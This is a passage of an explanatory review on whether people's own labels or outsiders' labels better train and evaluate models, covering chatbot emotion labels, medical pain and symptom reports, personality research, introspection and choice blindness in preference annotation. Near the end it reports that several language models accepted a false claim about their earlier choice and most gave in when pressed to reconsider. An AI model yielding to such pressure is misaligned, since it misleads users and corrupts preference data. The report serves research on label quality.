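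Self-labels gained more than any other source when more of the five earlier questions came from the same conversation as the new one, which suggests that habit isn't the whole explanation. A general habit should carry over from any conversation, whereas a worry about hair dye is most useful for predicting the next answer about hair dye. But the system asks four questions at a time in a pop-up, and a user in a hurry may give similar answers to all four, which would produce the same pattern.

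Outsiders could also have been at a disadvantage because they saw only the five most recent messages of a conversation and the first 300 characters of long chatbot replies. Ma and colleagues say that this was nearly always enough context, and the conversations were short, so the missing text probably explains little of the gap.

The habit may not matter much for a chatbot that asks its users questions, because the chatbot needs to predict how a user will answer, which depends partly on their reporting style. It matters more if engineers use the answers to decide who is distressed, because a model trained on the clicks of someone who always chooses "a bit annoyed" will classify that person as fine.

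### Costs and incentives

Echo paid users eight cents for each answer:

| | Cost per label | Time per label |
|---|---|---|
| Users | $0.08 | 10 seconds |
| Crowd workers | $0.17 | 18.2 seconds |
| Experts | $0.19 | 34 seconds |

The experts were unpaid, so the cost of their labels is based on an assumed wage of $20 an hour. Three crowd labels for the same text would cost about 50 cents. Ma and colleagues give no cost for labels from language models, which may well be cheaper than eight cents.

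Users' labels were cheap here because the users were already on the chatbot and had just written the message. In *CAREBench*, each writer's label cost more than an outsider's. The eight-cent figure excludes the cost of running a chatbot that people want to use, screening nearly a million messages and writing a question for each pop-up. The method also can't be used on an old archive whose writers can no longer be reached, though outsiders could start labelling it straight away.

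Paying users per answer also gave them a reason to answer quickly and often. Some repeatedly sent the chatbot particular phrases, hoping to get paid questions. The company banned the worst offenders and removed several thousand users from the analysis, including people who were outside the United States or hid their location. A user who asks about pools only to earn eight cents has no feelings about pools to report, and a filter will catch this only if the pattern is obvious. Oprea and Magdy had a linguist check their authors' explanations, but a click on one of four answers gives a checker much less evidence.

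Three of the six researchers, including the first author, belong to Echo Group, the company behind the chatbot, which has an interest in the result. According to its *For brands and agencies*, the company now sells surveys and advertising tests that people answer inside AI chats, and markets short "in-chat tasks" as a way to measure intent and emotion. The company keeps the list of features, the prompts and the details of its models secret, and the researchers withheld the conversations to protect users' privacy, so outsiders can't rerun the analysis. Ma and colleagues released the paper as a preprint, without peer review.

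None of this makes the figures wrong, and the paper does report unfavourable results, such as the banners' 24 clicks and the spamming. But its recommendation that author labelling become the "new gold standard" goes well beyond what a test of one chatbot and one kind of question can support.

### Later studies of chatbot users' own labels

No independent team appears to have repeated either experiment. Two studies from 2026 tested how well newer models recover chatbot users' own labels, but neither trained one model on users' labels and another on outside annotators' labels.

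In *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), 11 Americans held 200 conversations with chatbots on assigned topics such as money and friendship. The participants tagged their emotions as they went, then compared three versions of each reply. The study tested how well eleven language models, including Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, could predict the tags and preferences.

The best model, Opus 4.7, picked the reply that the participant preferred 64.6% of the time, against 50% by chance. Five of the 11 models produced rankings that were, on average, slightly negatively correlated with the participants' own. In a small pilot on seven conversations, three human outsiders scored between 50% and 72.2%. Newer models' labels therefore still don't match these participants' own, although 11 people are too few to represent chatbot users in general.

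Lubrano and colleagues also gave the models each participant's mood before the conversation and answers to personality and mental health questionnaires. This did not improve most models' overall scores. Self-reports may therefore help only when they closely relate to what the model has to predict, as the five earlier answers on echo did.

In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. The task was to identify which of 824 user messages came straight after such a reply, as 17.8% did. They scored models by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high if a model ranks those messages above the others. A random ranking would score about 17.8%.

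GPT-5.1, with no training on these labels, scored 25.9% from the user's message alone. BERT-small, a far smaller model, scored 33.1% after training on about 500 of the self-labelled messages. This hints that a few hundred self-labels can teach a small model something that a much larger one doesn't infer without them. But messages from the same conversation could appear in both the training and the test data, so BERT-small may have learned which topics or users went with dissatisfaction. It scored almost as well, 32.0%, when it read only the chatbot's reply and not the user's reaction.

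Users sometimes showed dissatisfaction only through a change in how they wrote. One user asked for an Instagram bio for a shop selling Apple Watches, disliked the result and replied "SHORTER". Methods that look for unusual messages often missed cases like this when they had only the latest message. The best method's score rose from 20.0% to 32.8% when Saito and colleagues also gave it the user's previous message.

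## Tests against outcomes that neither labeller supplies

The tests on chatbot users scored predictions against what the users had said or clicked, which favoured the users' own labels. Doctors and personality researchers can sometimes check both kinds of label against an independent outcome, such as death.

### A model trained on patients' pain reports

Doctors often judge osteoarthritis of the knee from an X-ray, which a radiologist grades from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale. Patients with high grades are more likely to get surgery. But many people with low grades report severe pain, and Black Americans report more pain than other patients with the same grade. Their extra pain might come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or the scale might miss painful damage, since it dates back decades and was based on white British patients.

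Pierson, Cutler, Leskovec, Mullainathan and Obermeyer tested these explanations by training a neural network to predict patients' pain reports from X-rays. Their results appear in slides on the National Academies website. The data covered 4,172 Americans aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or a high risk of it. The patients answered questions about pain during everyday movements, such as fully straightening the knee, and their answers gave each knee a score from 0 (worst pain) to 100 (no pain). The researchers trained the network on 2,877 of the patients and tested it on the other 1,295.

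Black patients' scores were 10.6 points worse on average. The researchers then compared patients whose knees looked equally damaged, first by the radiologists' grade and then by the network's prediction:

| Measure of damage | Remaining gap in pain | Share of the gap accounted for | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 points | | |
| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 points | 9% | 3–16% |
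| Network's prediction | 6.1 points | 43% | 33–56% |

The network also accounted for more of the gap between richer and poorer patients than the experts' scale did (32% against 16%), and more of the gap between those with and without a college degree (30% against 8%). This suggests that the X-rays contained signs of painful damage that the scale missed. Some or all of the remaining 57% of the racial gap may still come from inside the knee, since an X-ray can't show everything there.

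The comparison favours the network because the researchers trained it to predict reported pain and tested it on the same measure, whereas radiologists grade visible damage, not pain. The researchers reduced this advantage by converting each grade into the pain score that best fitted the training patients. The test still can't show that patients report their pain accurately.

However, the test avoids a bias that affected the experiment on echo, where users' answering habits could carry over from one answer to the next. The network receives only an X-ray from a patient it was not trained on, which doesn't directly show whether she tends to exaggerate. If pain reports reflected only such habits, the network could have learned little from them.

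The researchers checked several less interesting explanations for the result:

- The network might have recognised patients' race or income from the X-ray and guessed their pain from that. But its predictions still tracked pain after the researchers adjusted for race, income and education, and only slightly less closely.
- A continuous score might beat a five-level grade just by being finer. When the researchers cut the network's predictions into five levels of the same sizes as the grades, it still did better.
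- The network might have learned quirks of particular clinics. When it trained on four of the study's five sites and was tested on the fifth, it accounted for an average of 31% of the racial gap, compared with 7% for the grade.

The study's closest thing to an independent outcome was how patients fared later. Among patients who began with the same pain, those whose X-rays the network scored one standard deviation worse had 1.5 times the odds of severe pain at later visits. Their Kellgren–Lawrence grades also worsened slightly more, by 0.07 of a standard deviation. Radiologists assigned those later grades, so the network, which was trained on patients' labels, had predicted an outcome that patients didn't report.

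But the network was trained to predict the radiologists' grade and 18 other features that they record, such as bony growths, as well as the patients' pain. Its training error was the squared error on pain plus a weighted sum of the squared errors on those features. Some of its success may therefore come from the experts' labels, so the study is better evidence for adding patients' labels to the experts' than for replacing the experts' labels.

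A direct comparison would test this network against an identical one trained only on the radiologists' grades. The researchers did train a network of the same design to predict the grade, as a check on their methods, and it reproduced 87% of the grade's variation. Such a network would probably predict pain about as poorly as the grade itself does. When the researchers estimated pain from both the grade and the pain network's prediction, the grade added nothing statistically significant.

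Neither measure predicts an individual's pain well. The network explained 16% of the variation in pain, and the grade explained 10%. The researchers also couldn't tell which features of the knee the network used.

The result also depended on whose pain the network learned from. When the researchers retrained it without any Black patients, it accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did. Networks trained on equally large but more diverse groups accounted for an average of 4.9 times as much as the grade. Collecting self-labels from one group may therefore not be enough to predict what another group feels.

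If doctors used the network's score instead of the grade to decide who might need surgery, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified would rise from 11% to 22%. The researchers call this analysis speculative because they didn't see surgeons' decisions or find out whether the extra operations would help. A more basic obstacle, according to the slides, is the lack of data. Hospitals everywhere store X-rays with radiologists' readings, but X-rays matched with patients' pain reports are much harder to find.

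### Patients' and clinicians' reports of symptoms

Cancer researchers have tested both kinds of label against patients' deaths. In clinical trials, doctors and nurses usually report a treatment's side effects, rather than the patients who feel them. *Adverse symptom event reporting by patients vs clinicians* (Basch, Jia and colleagues, 2009) followed 163 people having chemotherapy for lung cancer. The follow-up lasted a year on average, and 67 of them died during it. At each visit, the patient and the clinician independently reported six symptoms and used the Karnofsky Performance Status scale to rate how well the patient could manage everyday life. Memorial Sloan Kettering, the hospital that treated the patients, lists the symptoms as fatigue, pain, nausea, vomiting, diarrhoea and constipation in *Cancer Patients and Doctors Report Drug Side Effects Differently*.

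The researchers then tested whether patients who had reached a given level of severity were more likely to die or go to an emergency room. Clinicians' Karnofsky ratings and their reports of fatigue, nausea and constipation were significantly associated with these events, but patients' own reports of the same four items were not.

The evidence is strongest for fatigue and the Karnofsky rating, which both had p-values below 0.001. A conservative correction for testing seven items would require a p-value below about 0.007, and nausea (0.01) and constipation (0.038) are above that threshold. A significant result for clinicians and a non-significant one for patients also doesn't prove that the two results differ significantly.

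Clinicians may have done better because they knew more about the illness. They could have seen a patient's scans and blood tests and known how similar patients had fared, but they couldn't have learned from any of this how tired she felt. They can also affect one of the outcomes, since a clinician worried about a patient may send her to the emergency room.

Some of the difference could come from how the two groups used the scale. Patients generally reported symptoms earlier and more often than clinicians did, so a patient who gave herself a certain grade may have been less ill than one whose clinician gave her the same grade. Patients also completed reports at only 80% of visits, while clinicians did so at 95%. If patients mostly missed reports because they felt too ill to complete them, their labels would have lost some of the most useful cases.

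Death isn't a measure of fatigue, since a woman can be right that she is exhausted and still live for years. Clinicians' fatigue ratings may have predicted death because they also reflected how sick the patient looked, which would make them better at predicting death but no more accurate about fatigue.

Basch and colleagues compared both sets of symptom reports with the EQ-5D, a short questionnaire about daily health, and found that the patients' reports matched it more closely. Patients normally complete the EQ-5D themselves, so this result probably favours their labels for the same reason that other self-report criteria do. Basch and colleagues recommend including both kinds of report in trial results and drug labels.

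Other research shows that clinicians can miss many symptoms. *Developing tumor-specific PRO-CTCAE item sets* cites an analysis of three trials in which physicians under-reported symptoms in 41% to 74% of cases, and severe symptoms in 13% to 50%. In *Patient‐reported symptom burden as a prognostic factor*, a study of people about to start treatment for advanced bowel cancer, physicians gave almost every patient a grade of 0 for eight symptoms, but 55 of the 137 patients said that at least one of those symptoms troubled them "quite a bit" or "very much". The trial admitted only patients with mild symptoms or none, which may have encouraged low grades. Grades that are the same for nearly every patient can't predict which patients will do worse.

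Clinicians are better at grading symptoms that leave visible signs. In *Health-Related Quality of Life during Chemoradiation in Locally Advanced Rectal Cancer*, their grades matched patients' reports best for diarrhoea, with a correlation of 0.58, and very poorly for insomnia. Even so, some patients whom clinicians had graded 0 for diarrhoea reported quite a lot of it.

Patients' reports can also be useful because someone acts on them. *Developing tumor-specific PRO-CTCAE item sets* describes a randomised trial, also led by Basch, in which patients reported symptoms every week and the system alerted their clinicians. After six months, quality of life had improved for a larger share of these patients than of those receiving standard care, and worsened for a smaller share. *Impact of Remote Symptom Monitoring With Electronic Patient-Reported Outcomes* found about a third fewer hospital admissions,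 emergency visits and deaths combined among patients who reported symptoms remotely than among similar patients who didn't. This study wasn't randomised, so the patients who took part may have been healthier or more organised in ways that the matching missed.

Such trials measure something different from predictive accuracy. If a report of severe nausea leads a nurse to change a prescription, the change may prevent the emergency visit that the report would have predicted. In a hospital that responds well to patients' reports, those reports could look like poor predictors because the response prevents the outcomes they would have predicted.

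### Which traits other people judge better

Personality researchers have tried to predict when the outsider will be right. The best-known attempt is Simine Vazire's 2010 self–other knowledge asymmetry model. *The self–other knowledge asymmetry in cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence, and creativity* explains that she began with the Johari window, an older diagram that sorts facts about a person into those known to everyone, only to the person, only to others, and to nobody.

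Vazire's model uses two properties of a trait to predict who will judge it more accurately, the person or others. The first is how easily others can observe it. People should know their own anxiety better than their friends do, because much of it never shows. The second is how much people care whether they have the trait. Intelligence is flattering and quietness is fairly neutral, so people should find it harder to judge their own intelligence fairly than their own quietness, and others should judge their intelligence better than they do.

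Vazire writes in the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010) that the motives behind this second prediction distort people's views of themselves in many directions, so the prediction doesn't imply that everyone flatters themselves. If everyone overrated their intelligence by ten points, their ratings would still rank people correctly, and a model could subtract ten. When some people overrate themselves and others underrate themselves, subtracting a fixed amount doesn't correct the ratings.

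Vazire tested the model by having 165 participants complete laboratory tasks and collecting ratings of each participant from the participant, friends and strangers. Each participant rated themselves and the other members of their group on 40 traits, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010). As the model predicted, people rated their own sadness and anxiety more accurately than friends or strangers did.

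Vazire writes in an article for the Association for Psychological Science that people's ratings of their own intelligence and attractiveness had almost no relationship to reality. Close friends and relatives often gave even more flattering ratings, but still rated the most intelligent people higher than the least intelligent. Outsiders' ratings can therefore be biased on average and still distinguish between people better than self-ratings do.

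Later work on abilities found a more mixed pattern. *Believing in one's abilities* summarises a series of studies that compared self-ratings and others' ratings:

| | Others judged accurately | Others judged less accurately |
|---|---|---|
| **Self judged accurately** | Numerical ability, creativity | Understanding oneself and other people |
| **Self judged less accurately** | Verbal ability | Some abilities in some of the studies |

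The model doesn't obviously explain why people judge their numerical ability accurately but their verbal ability poorly, since most people would like to have both. One possible reason is that school gives clearer feedback on sums than on speech.

The choice of criterion can also produce results that contradict the model's first prediction. In the study by Kolar and colleagues, acquaintances predicted people's laboratory behaviour better than the people themselves did, even when the trait was feeling cheated and victimised by life, according to W. W. Norton. That feeling is private, but the researchers could score only how it showed in behaviour, which is also what acquaintances see.

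In a report on a later project, Vazire describes the laboratory results as preliminary and concludes that people know themselves about as well as others know them, but no better.

### Recordings of everyday life

Vazire and Mehl recorded students' everyday lives to avoid the drawbacks of both laboratory tasks and self-reported behaviour. Eighty students first rated how much they did things such as talking on the phone, arguing or singing, compared with the average person. They then spent four days carrying a small audio recorder that switched on for 30 seconds every 12.5 minutes. Research assistants used the recordings to code what each student was doing. Parents, friends and partners supplied 182 ratings of the same students.

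Before seeing these results, the researchers asked 61 other people how accurate such ratings would be. These respondents expected people to know their own behaviour better than close acquaintances would for 24 of the 25 behaviours, all except laughing. Yet across the 20 behaviours that the recordings could measure properly, self-ratings and the others' combined ratings had the same average correlation with the recorded behaviour, 0.26. The average for a single friend's ratings was 0.23, so the accuracy of the combined ratings didn't depend much on having several raters.

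A correlation of 0.26 is low, but four days is a small sample, so even a perfect rating of someone's usual habits would match the recordings imperfectly. The study also covered only behaviours that a microphone could pick up. It is strong evidence that people have no general advantage in predicting their own conduct, but it didn't test whether they know their own feelings. It also compared participants with people who had known them for years, not with strangers reading one message.

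### Performance at school and work

Connelly and Ones (2010), in *An Other Perspective on Personality*, combined 263 samples covering 44,178 people whom others had rated. Others' personality ratings predicted academic achievement and job performance substantially better than self-ratings did, and added information that the self-ratings lacked.

Colleagues might have an unfair advantage here because they see how someone behaves at work and don't need to know what the person is like in general. *A narrower scope or a clearer lens for personality* tested this with 291 raters of 97 people. Observers' ratings still had an advantage over self-ratings when the observers knew the person only outside work, so seeing the person at work can't be the whole explanation.

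However, job performance is often measured by a supervisor's opinion, which is itself an outside label. A confident, friendly employee may impress both his friends and his boss without doing better work. Vazire and Mehl cite a laboratory exercise with a similar weakness, since the people who rated performance in a group task were psychologists observing it. Participants' ratings of one another correlated with the psychologists' ratings at 0.84, compared with 0.58 for their ratings of themselves.

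Medical and military outcomes have less of this problem. In studies that Vazire and Mehl review, a spouse's rating of how well a heart failure patient could cope predicted survival over four years, even after accounting for the patient's own rating. Spouses' ratings of patients' hostility were associated with calcium deposits in the patients' arteries, while patients' ratings of their own hostility were not. Other people's ratings of recruits' personality disorders helped predict who would leave the military early, beyond what the recruits said about themselves.

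The spouses, friends and colleagues in these studies had much more information about the person than a paid annotator does. Connelly and Ones explain why with a four-step model by the psychologist David Funder. The person must do something that reveals the trait, and the observer must be in a position to see it, notice it and interpret it correctly. An annotator with a single post can judge the trait only if the writer revealed it there, and careful reading improves only the noticing and interpreting.

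Connelly and Ones found that seeing someone often didn't make observers substantially more accurate unless they also had a close relationship with the person. Closeness helped most with traits that are hard to see, such as emotional stability, and very little with traits that people want others to see in them, such as agreeableness. A friend may know about someone's worries because she confided in him, and then his more accurate label comes partly from her own reports.

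Strangers can still predict a person's behaviour well when the behaviour is obvious. In one experiment that Vazire and Mehl cite, people who had only briefly met someone predicted that person's outgoing behaviour with an average correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.39 for the person's own prediction.

### Computers as outside judges

A computer can examine far more of someone's behaviour than an acquaintance remembers. *Toward Psychoinformatics* describes a study in which Kosinski and colleagues predicted the personality traits of more than 58,000 Facebook users from the pages those users had "liked". The predictions had correlations of 0.29 to 0.43 with the users' own questionnaire answers, depending on the trait. At a correlation of 0.40, the predictions and the answers share 16% of their variation.

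Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015) also predicted personality from likes. According to *Authentic self-expression on social media is associated with greater subjective well-being*, they split people into ten groups and predicted each group's traits with a model trained on the other nine. Each prediction was therefore an outside label, but the model had learned how likes relate to personality from thousands of other people's self-labels.

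Since the questionnaire is the person's own account, only an independent outcome could show that a model describes someone more accurately than they describe themselves. If shy people tended to describe themselves as slightly more outgoing than they are, and did so inconsistently, a model trained on thousands of them might average out those errors. It could then predict someone's social life better than their own answers do. The model wouldn't correct an error that everyone with similar likes makes in the same direction.

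In *Beyond Self-Reports* (2025), newer language models judged artificial characters instead of people. The study compared agents' ratings of their own personalities with ratings by other agents that had observed them, using human raters' judgments as the standard. The observers' ratings were closer to the human ones on every trait, but the agents' self-ratings had slightly higher rank correlations with the human ratings for conscientiousness and, in some cases, for extraversion. With only 16 valid samples of human ratings, this is weak evidence even about artificial characters, and human raters are outsiders too.

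### When each label predicts better

Sorted by what they try to predict, the results look like this:

| Outcome | Better label | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Pain and daily health | Patient's | Patients also supply the criterion |
| Anxiety and sadness | The person's own | Evidence comes mainly from the laboratory |
| Death and emergency visits during chemotherapy | Clinician's | Patients' reports had more gaps |
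| Everyday audible behaviour | Neither | Four days of recordings |
| Intelligence and attractiveness | Other people's | Raters knew the person or met them face to face |
| Performance at school and work | Other people's | Other people often judge the performance |

People's own labels work best for learning how they feel. Outsiders' labels are better at predicting many events and achievements, especially when the outsiders know the person well or have expert knowledge. An engineer who wants a chatbot to notice distress therefore has good reason to train it on users' own reports, while one who wants to predict which patients will need emergency care would be unwise to leave out clinicians' labels.

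Using both labels helps when each contains information that the other lacks. If two ratings are equally accurate, with a correlation r with the outcome, and correlate with each other at c, the best combination of the two has a correlation of

r × √(2 / (1 + c))

In Vazire and Mehl's recordings, each rating's correlation with behaviour (r) averaged 0.26 and the correlation between the two ratings (c) averaged 0.38, which gives a combined correlation of about 0.31. Together, the ratings would explain roughly 10% of the variation in behaviour, compared with 7% for either alone. This estimate is rough because it uses averages across 20 very different behaviours. If the students and their friends had agreed perfectly, the second rating would have added nothing. Disagreement between a person and an outsider can therefore be useful, and a project that keeps only one of the labels loses that information.

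None of these outcomes can settle what someone wants. A survival rate doesn't show whether a patient would have preferred a shorter life with less treatment, so studies of relatives' guesses about patients' wishes have to check the guesses against the patients' own answers.

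## Experiments on how well people know their own minds

Checking a relative's guess against a patient's own answer makes sense only if patients know what they want. Philosophers have long argued that people have special access to their own minds, but in psychology experiments, people have misidentified the reasons for their choices, defended choices they never made and mispredicted what they would enjoy. Still, people can know what they prefer without knowing why or how much they will enjoy it, and most preference labels require only that they know what they prefer.

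### What privileged access means

The strongest claims about self-knowledge are that people are infallible or omniscient about their own mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on self-knowledge calls a person infallible about a mental state if she can't be wrong when she thinks she is in it, and omniscient about it if she can't be in it without knowing. Suppose Kate trusts her mother but believes her therapist when he tells her that she distrusts her mother. She is wrong to think she distrusts her mother, so she isn't infallible. She also doesn't know that she trusts her, so she isn't omniscient. Few philosophers, if any, now make either claim about every mental state. The claims are most plausible for sensations, since many philosophers see no difference between how a pain feels and how it really is.

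A weaker and more popular claim is that self-knowledge is more secure than other knowledge of the world, such as what people learn by looking. The choice between a person's own labels and annotators' labels depends instead on whether she knows her mental states better than they do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person with privileged access as better placed than anyone else to know her own states, so she can make mistakes as long as outsiders would make more.

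Many philosophers also think that people learn about their own minds by a method nobody else can use. Traditionally, this method was thought to be looking inward, but Gareth Evans suggested that people discover their beliefs by looking outward. If someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you think about world affairs, not about yourself. Gertler (2011), in *Self-knowledge and the transparency of belief*, objects that this may create a new belief instead of revealing an old one. A sincere answer could then fail to reflect what you believed before you were asked.

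On another view, people's authority over their own minds is a social convention. If someone says "I believe that it's raining", replying "no, you don't" breaks the rules of conversation, whether or not the speaker has any special knowledge. Such a convention would make it polite to accept people's self-labels, but it wouldn't make the labels accurate.

Experiments can't easily settle how reliable introspection is. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel together studied a person's reports of her momentary experiences and still disagreed about how reliable such reports are. Brain scans don't provide an independent check, because researchers can recognise pain on a scan only after matching earlier scans with people's reports of pain. Experimenters have therefore concentrated on questions whose answers they can check, such as what influenced a choice or which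 option someone picked.

### The reasons people give

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one (recounted in Wu, 2026, *Aligning to Illusions*). Nobody mentioned position, and people instead explained their choices by differences in quality that didn't exist.

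They knew which pair they had chosen but were wrong about why. Their choices would still be poor training labels, because a model trained on them might learn to rate stockings higher when they are on the right. Engineers can reduce this problem by randomising the order of the pairs, even if nobody knows that the order affected the choices.

Nisbett and Wilson also review an experiment by Bem and McConnell, who had people write essays against their own opinions. Those who felt they had freely chosen to write moved towards the view they had argued for. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion as the old one. A comparison group remembered its earlier opinions accurately. This suggests that self-labels are more reliable when researchers collect them soon after the event, as Ma and colleagues did on echo.

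Some of the studies in the review also seem to cast doubt on self-reports of feelings. In one, people who were afraid of snakes looked at slides while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat. The sound sped up when they were warned of an electric shock but not when they saw pictures of snakes. Afterwards they approached a live boa constrictor more closely than people who knew the sounds were fake, but they didn't say they were less afraid. Nisbett and Wilson found that most of the experiments they reviewed likewise changed people's behaviour but not their reports.

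They take this as evidence that people can fail to notice their own responses. But a person can become more willing to approach a snake while staying just as afraid of it, in which case her report that she is just as afraid is correct. The experiment uses distance from the snake as a proxy for fear, so it can't show which explanation is right.

Nisbett and Wilson argue more broadly that people explain their choices much as an observer would. If you say you liked a film because of the acting, you may be judging that good acting is a plausible reason to like a film, and a friend who shares your assumptions would guess the same. Your explanation will be right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, but not when it is something like an item's position on a table. In both cases, you may be unable to observe directly the process that produced your opinion.

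This would weaken the case for asking people why they chose something, but people often know more of the relevant facts than an observer does. The student knows she slept for three hours, even if she has to infer that tiredness caused her bad mood. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wilson later accepted that people have privileged access to the causes of their responses when those causes are conscious. The encyclopedia adds that the experiments don't test whether people know what they are thinking or feeling now.

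### When people know how they choose

More recent work by Adam Morris and colleagues had more favourable results. They compared people's reports of how they weighed the attributes of different options with weights estimated from their choices, and found the reports largely accurate.

For example, suppose a renter says that a bus ride ten minutes shorter is worth £50 a month to her. If she usually accepts a flat that is ten minutes closer and costs £40 a month more, but rejects one that costs £60 more, her choices support her report. If she also accepts the flat that costs £60 more, she has underestimated how much she dislikes the bus.

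This is consistent with the stockings experiment. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to give accurate reports when the reasons for a choice are visible and plausible, as rent and travel time are for the renter. But their explanation works less well if people also report accurately how their own weights differ from other people's, because an observer can guess that renters care about travel time without knowing how much this renter minds the bus. The renter might know this from introspection or from remembering her earlier choices, but the difference matters little for training a model.

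### Failing to notice a switched choice

Choice blindness is failing to notice that someone has switched the option you chose. In a 2005 experiment by Johansson, Hall and colleagues, people picked the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph, then asked them to explain their choice. According to Wu, people noticed 13% of the switches at the time, and many gave detailed, confident reasons for preferring a face they had rejected.

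Hall, Johansson and Strandberg ran a similar experiment in 2012, secretly reversing some of people's answers to a survey of moral opinions. Participants immediately noticed between a third and a half of the reversals, but some defended the opposite of what they had just said. They noticed more often than people in the study of faces did, which suggests that people keep track of their moral opinions more closely than a passing preference between strangers' faces, though the two studies used different tricks. Wu also cites later work in which false feedback about a choice changed what people chose afterward, and reversing their answers to political questions shifted their voting intentions.

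These results are strong evidence that people can confidently explain choices they didn't make. They are weaker evidence about whether the original choice reflected a stable preference, because someone may prefer a face but not remember it well enough to notice that it was switched for another. Showing people the same two faces again, without a switch, would test that better.

### Predicting enjoyment

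In 2009 Daniel Gilbert and colleagues tested how well people predict their feelings, which is different from reporting them. They asked women at a university to predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. The women based some predictions on information about the man and others only on another woman's report of how much she had enjoyed a date with him. Predictions based on the other woman's report were more accurate. An experiment in which people predicted how they would feel about a peer's evaluation of them had the same result. People wrongly expected information about the event itself to be more useful.

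The outsider in this study gave a self-label for her own experience rather than guessing what someone else felt, and her label helped because the two women reacted similarly. The standard for a correct prediction was also a self-label, each woman's report of how much she had enjoyed her date. The study therefore supports asking people about experiences after they happen and using their answers to predict how similar people will react.

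The same reasoning applies to a chatbot. A user who has read two replies can say which she prefers. But if engineers want to know whether she will be pleased with a month of blunt feedback on her essays, they would do better to ask people who have had a month of it than to ask her. Her explanation of why she likes blunt feedback could suggest what to test next, but it isn't reliable enough to accept without testing.

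### Switching annotators' preferences

Wu tested choice blindness on the kind of task that produces preference data. Fifty online workers each read 20 pairs of chatbot replies and picked the better reply in each pair. For ten of the pairs, the workers then saw a new page with a single reply, presented as the one they had chosen, and were asked for a written reason. On four of those ten pages, the reply was the one they had rejected.

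Workers objected to only 18 of the 200 switches, so 91% passed without an objection. But their written reasons give a more mixed picture:

| Worker's written reason | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objected that the reply was the wrong one | 18 | 9.0% |
| Fitted the reply they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Fitted the switched reply | 42 | 21.0% |
| Was too vague to fit either | 71 | 35.5% |

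In one case, a worker picked a brief explanation of how Lucifer came to be called the morning star. The page then swapped in a reply that described Lucifer as a planet, and the worker praised this reply as specific and accurate. More often, workers gave reasons that fit the original reply. For example, another worker praised extra detail about what Columbus wanted to do, which only the original reply contained. This worker seems to have remembered what they liked without noticing, or at least without mentioning, the switch.

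The 91% therefore probably overstates how many switches went unnoticed. Eleven workers objected at least once, and nine others didn't object during the task but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Some pairs may also have been hard to tell apart from memory, because Wu's selection rule allowed replies that differed in little more than a tenth of their characters. Language models sorted the written reasons into the categories above, though Wu also reports a manual check.

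Wu argues that it makes no difference whether workers silently notice the switch, since a worker who notices a wrong label but doesn't object leaves it in the data. That is true if something has changed the label, but in this experiment each worker chose before the switch, and ordinary annotation software would have recorded that choice correctly. The study shows that workers' explanations can be unreliable. To find out whether their labels are unreliable too, researchers would have to give them the same pairs again, which Wu lists as future work.

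Replacing the workers with language models doesn't clearly solve the problem. Wu had 15 models from 2024 and 2025 choose between replies, then calmly told each one that it had preferred the other reply. Nine models almost always corrected the mistake, while the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. But the models could reread their earlier answer and reasons. When the earlier answer gave only the choice, one model went from accepting the mistake 1.5% of the time to 51.7%, though six of the models still caught nearly every mistake. Most models also gave in when Wu said the other reply was much better and asked them to reconsider, with a median rate of 91.4% across 13 models.

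### How much unstable labels matter

Wu also estimated how much unstable labels could harm reward models by training them on a set of 160,800 human comparisons with some of the labels reversed. Reversing 10% of the labels at random reduced the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected replies halved when about 16% of the labels were reversed, compared with about 33% for a larger model.

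A reward model can still rank replies correctly when the gap between their scores is halved. Suppose people choose reply A over reply B 90% of the time. The reward model's usual formula gives A a lead of about 2.2 points. If 16.3% of the labels are reversed by accident, A wins only 77% of the recorded comparisons, and its lead falls to about 1.2 points. A still ranks first, and the smaller lead correctly reflects the less reliable labels.

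Label errors did more harm when they clustered on close decisions. Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, and the smaller model's preference changed on 40% of test pairs. Reversing the labels on the 30% with the largest gaps changed its preference on only 23%. People's preferences are also likely to be least stable on close decisions, so tests that use random errors may understate the problem.

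### Answers without a settled preference

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues, the earlier and later answers were only weakly related. Many people apparently had no real opinion, or "non-attitudes", and had answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Later surveys found that adding a "don't know" option could greatly change the results.

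People can also construct a preference on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind. They may react differently to the same treatment when it is described as having a "90% survival rate" rather than a "10% mortality rate". Some people choose A over B but give B the higher score when they rate the options separately. Unlike a non-attitude, a constructed preference reveals something about what matters to the person, but asking in a different way may change the answer.

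Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that engineers should check for both problems before combining people's labels. They propose four checks:

| Check | How it works | What inconsistency may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Repeat the same question later | A non-attitude |
| Wording | Ask the same thing in different words | A constructed preference |
| Order | Swap the order of the options | Too little effort |
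| Related questions | Compare answers about the same value | No coherent position |

A basic consistency check is cheap. For a job with 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, repeating 5% of the questions would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend putting at least 20 other questions between the original and the repeat, so that annotators don't answer from memory.

Consistent labels may still measure the wrong thing. One annotator may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both will pass consistency checks, even though their labels measure different things. To detect this, researchers have to compare groups of annotators statistically or ask people how they understood the instructions.

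### Inconsistent ratings in two datasets

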